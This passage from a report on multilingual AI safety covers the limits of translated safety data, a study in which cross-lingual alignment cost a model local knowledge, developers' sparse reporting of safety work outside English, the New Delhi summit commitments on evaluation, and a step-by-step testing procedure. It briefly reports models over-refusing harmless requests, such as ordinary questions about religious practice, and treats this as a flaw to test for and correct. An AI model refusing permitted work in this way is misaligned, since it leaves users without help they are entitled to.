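Translating English data can't teach a model about harms that the English data never mentions. Lucas and colleagues give the examples of caste-based slurs in South Asia and sectarian incitement in the Middle East. They recommend universal standards for harms such as weapons instructions and child sexual abuse material and, for local harms, standards set by the affected communities. These communities can also identify harmless requests that a model refuses, such as ordinary questions about religious practice that it mistakes for extremism.

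Tests have the same gap as training data. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from health care. Tuberculosis is a major disease in India but much rarer in Western countries, so a translated Western health test may leave out the questions Indian users have about it. A model could pass that test in Hindi and still give poor advice about tuberculosis.

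Pushing other languages to match English can also remove a model's local knowledge. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) applied four such methods to a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. One trained the model on translated instructions, one rewarded it for answering in the user's language, one trained its middle layers to represent translations similarly, and one moved its internal states toward English while it ran. They tested the results in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

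They used one set of questions whose answers are the same everywhere and another whose answers depend on the culture. For the second set, they removed phrases such as "in Greece", so the model had to infer the country from the language. All four methods raised average accuracy on the universal questions, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but lowered it on the cultural ones. The method that rewarded answers in the user's language gained 1.9 points on the universal questions and lost 3.4 on the cultural ones. Training on translated instructions reduced accuracy on the cultural questions the least.

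Some of this loss may be less serious than it sounds, because a user's language doesn't always reveal their country. A Spanish speaker who asks about school holidays may live in Mexico, but the test counted only Spain's answer as correct. Other losses affect safety directly. Han and colleagues give the example of someone asking for the emergency number. A model that has drifted toward English might answer "911" whatever language the question is in. The study gives developers a reason to include local questions when they retest a model, though it doesn't show that translated refusals cause the same loss, because none of the four methods was safety training.

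### What developers report and what they have promised

Public evidence suggests that many developers have released multilingual models without much multilingual safety training. Yong and colleagues looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. Of the 24 that had a system report, 20 supported many languages, but only five reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. The count dates from 2025, and some developers may have done such work without reporting it. But the Frontier Model Forum wrote in July 2026 that safety training rarely occurs outside English and, where it does, covers only a handful of high-resource languages.

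Safety research is also concentrated on English. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. In 2024, 118 safety papers covered only English and 35 covered other languages. About half of the English-only papers did not state which language was studied. The team recommends that developers warn users when a model has had no safety alignment in their language.

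Governments and companies have begun to address testing. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. One of the two commitments, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", involves developing "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise that support evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

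This wording concerns evaluation, so a company could honor it without adding any training data in another language. Bhatia and colleagues welcome the commitment but note that it isn't binding. They want independent researchers to run some of the tests and companies to publish the results of the tests they run themselves. In the other commitment, companies agreed to publish anonymized, aggregated information about how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). If they broke this down by language, outsiders could estimate how many people a given failure affects.

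The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends reporting results for each language instead of a single score, checking automated judges separately in each language, and testing the model separately from the finished product. The last step helps a developer choose the right fix for a failure. If the model refuses properly but a filter in the product misses harmful Telugu text, more alignment data won't fix the filter.

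### A procedure for developers

1. **Set limits before testing.** List the languages the product will support, and add others that the model understands well enough for someone to misuse. For each language, set limits on harmful compliance and over-refusal and a minimum standard of usefulness, with stricter limits for more serious harms.

2. **Test every language on the list.** Use matched harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary tasks. Have native speakers write additional requests about local harms and check a sample of the judge's labels. Count refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant replies separately, and test the model both with and without the product's other safeguards.

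3. **Find the cause of each gap.** The table matches common findings with the data most likely to help. These pairings are inferences from the experiments, which did not test them as a set.

| Finding | Likely cause | Data to add |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't state the goal of a request | It knows the language poorly | Ordinary text and instructions in that language |
| It understands and refuses in English, but complies when replying in the user's language | It has learned too little about refusing in that language | English requests paired with refusals in that language |
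| It understands but complies in either reply language | The request doesn't trigger refusal | Harmful requests with refusals, and similar harmless ones with helpful answers |
| It refuses translated requests but answers local ones | It doesn't recognize the local harm | Examples written by native speakers |
| It refuses too many harmless requests | Its safety training is too broad | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, with helpful answers |
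| It gives foreign facts or advice | It has lost or never learned local knowledge | Local questions and answers |

4. **Keep some languages out of the new data.** Choose languages that differ in script, language family and amount of pretraining text. Results in these languages indicate how the model will behave in the many languages that nobody tests. If the budget allows, train several versions with different languages left out, as Miao and colleagues did, because one left-out language can improve far more than another.

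5. **Retest, then decide language by language.** Repeat all the tests with new prompts, including the ones for over-refusal and local knowledge. If the trained languages improve and the left-out ones don't, the developer has covered more languages without improving transfer, and every further language will need its own data. If a language still misses its limits, the developer can add data and test again, restrict what the product does in that language, or delay its release there.
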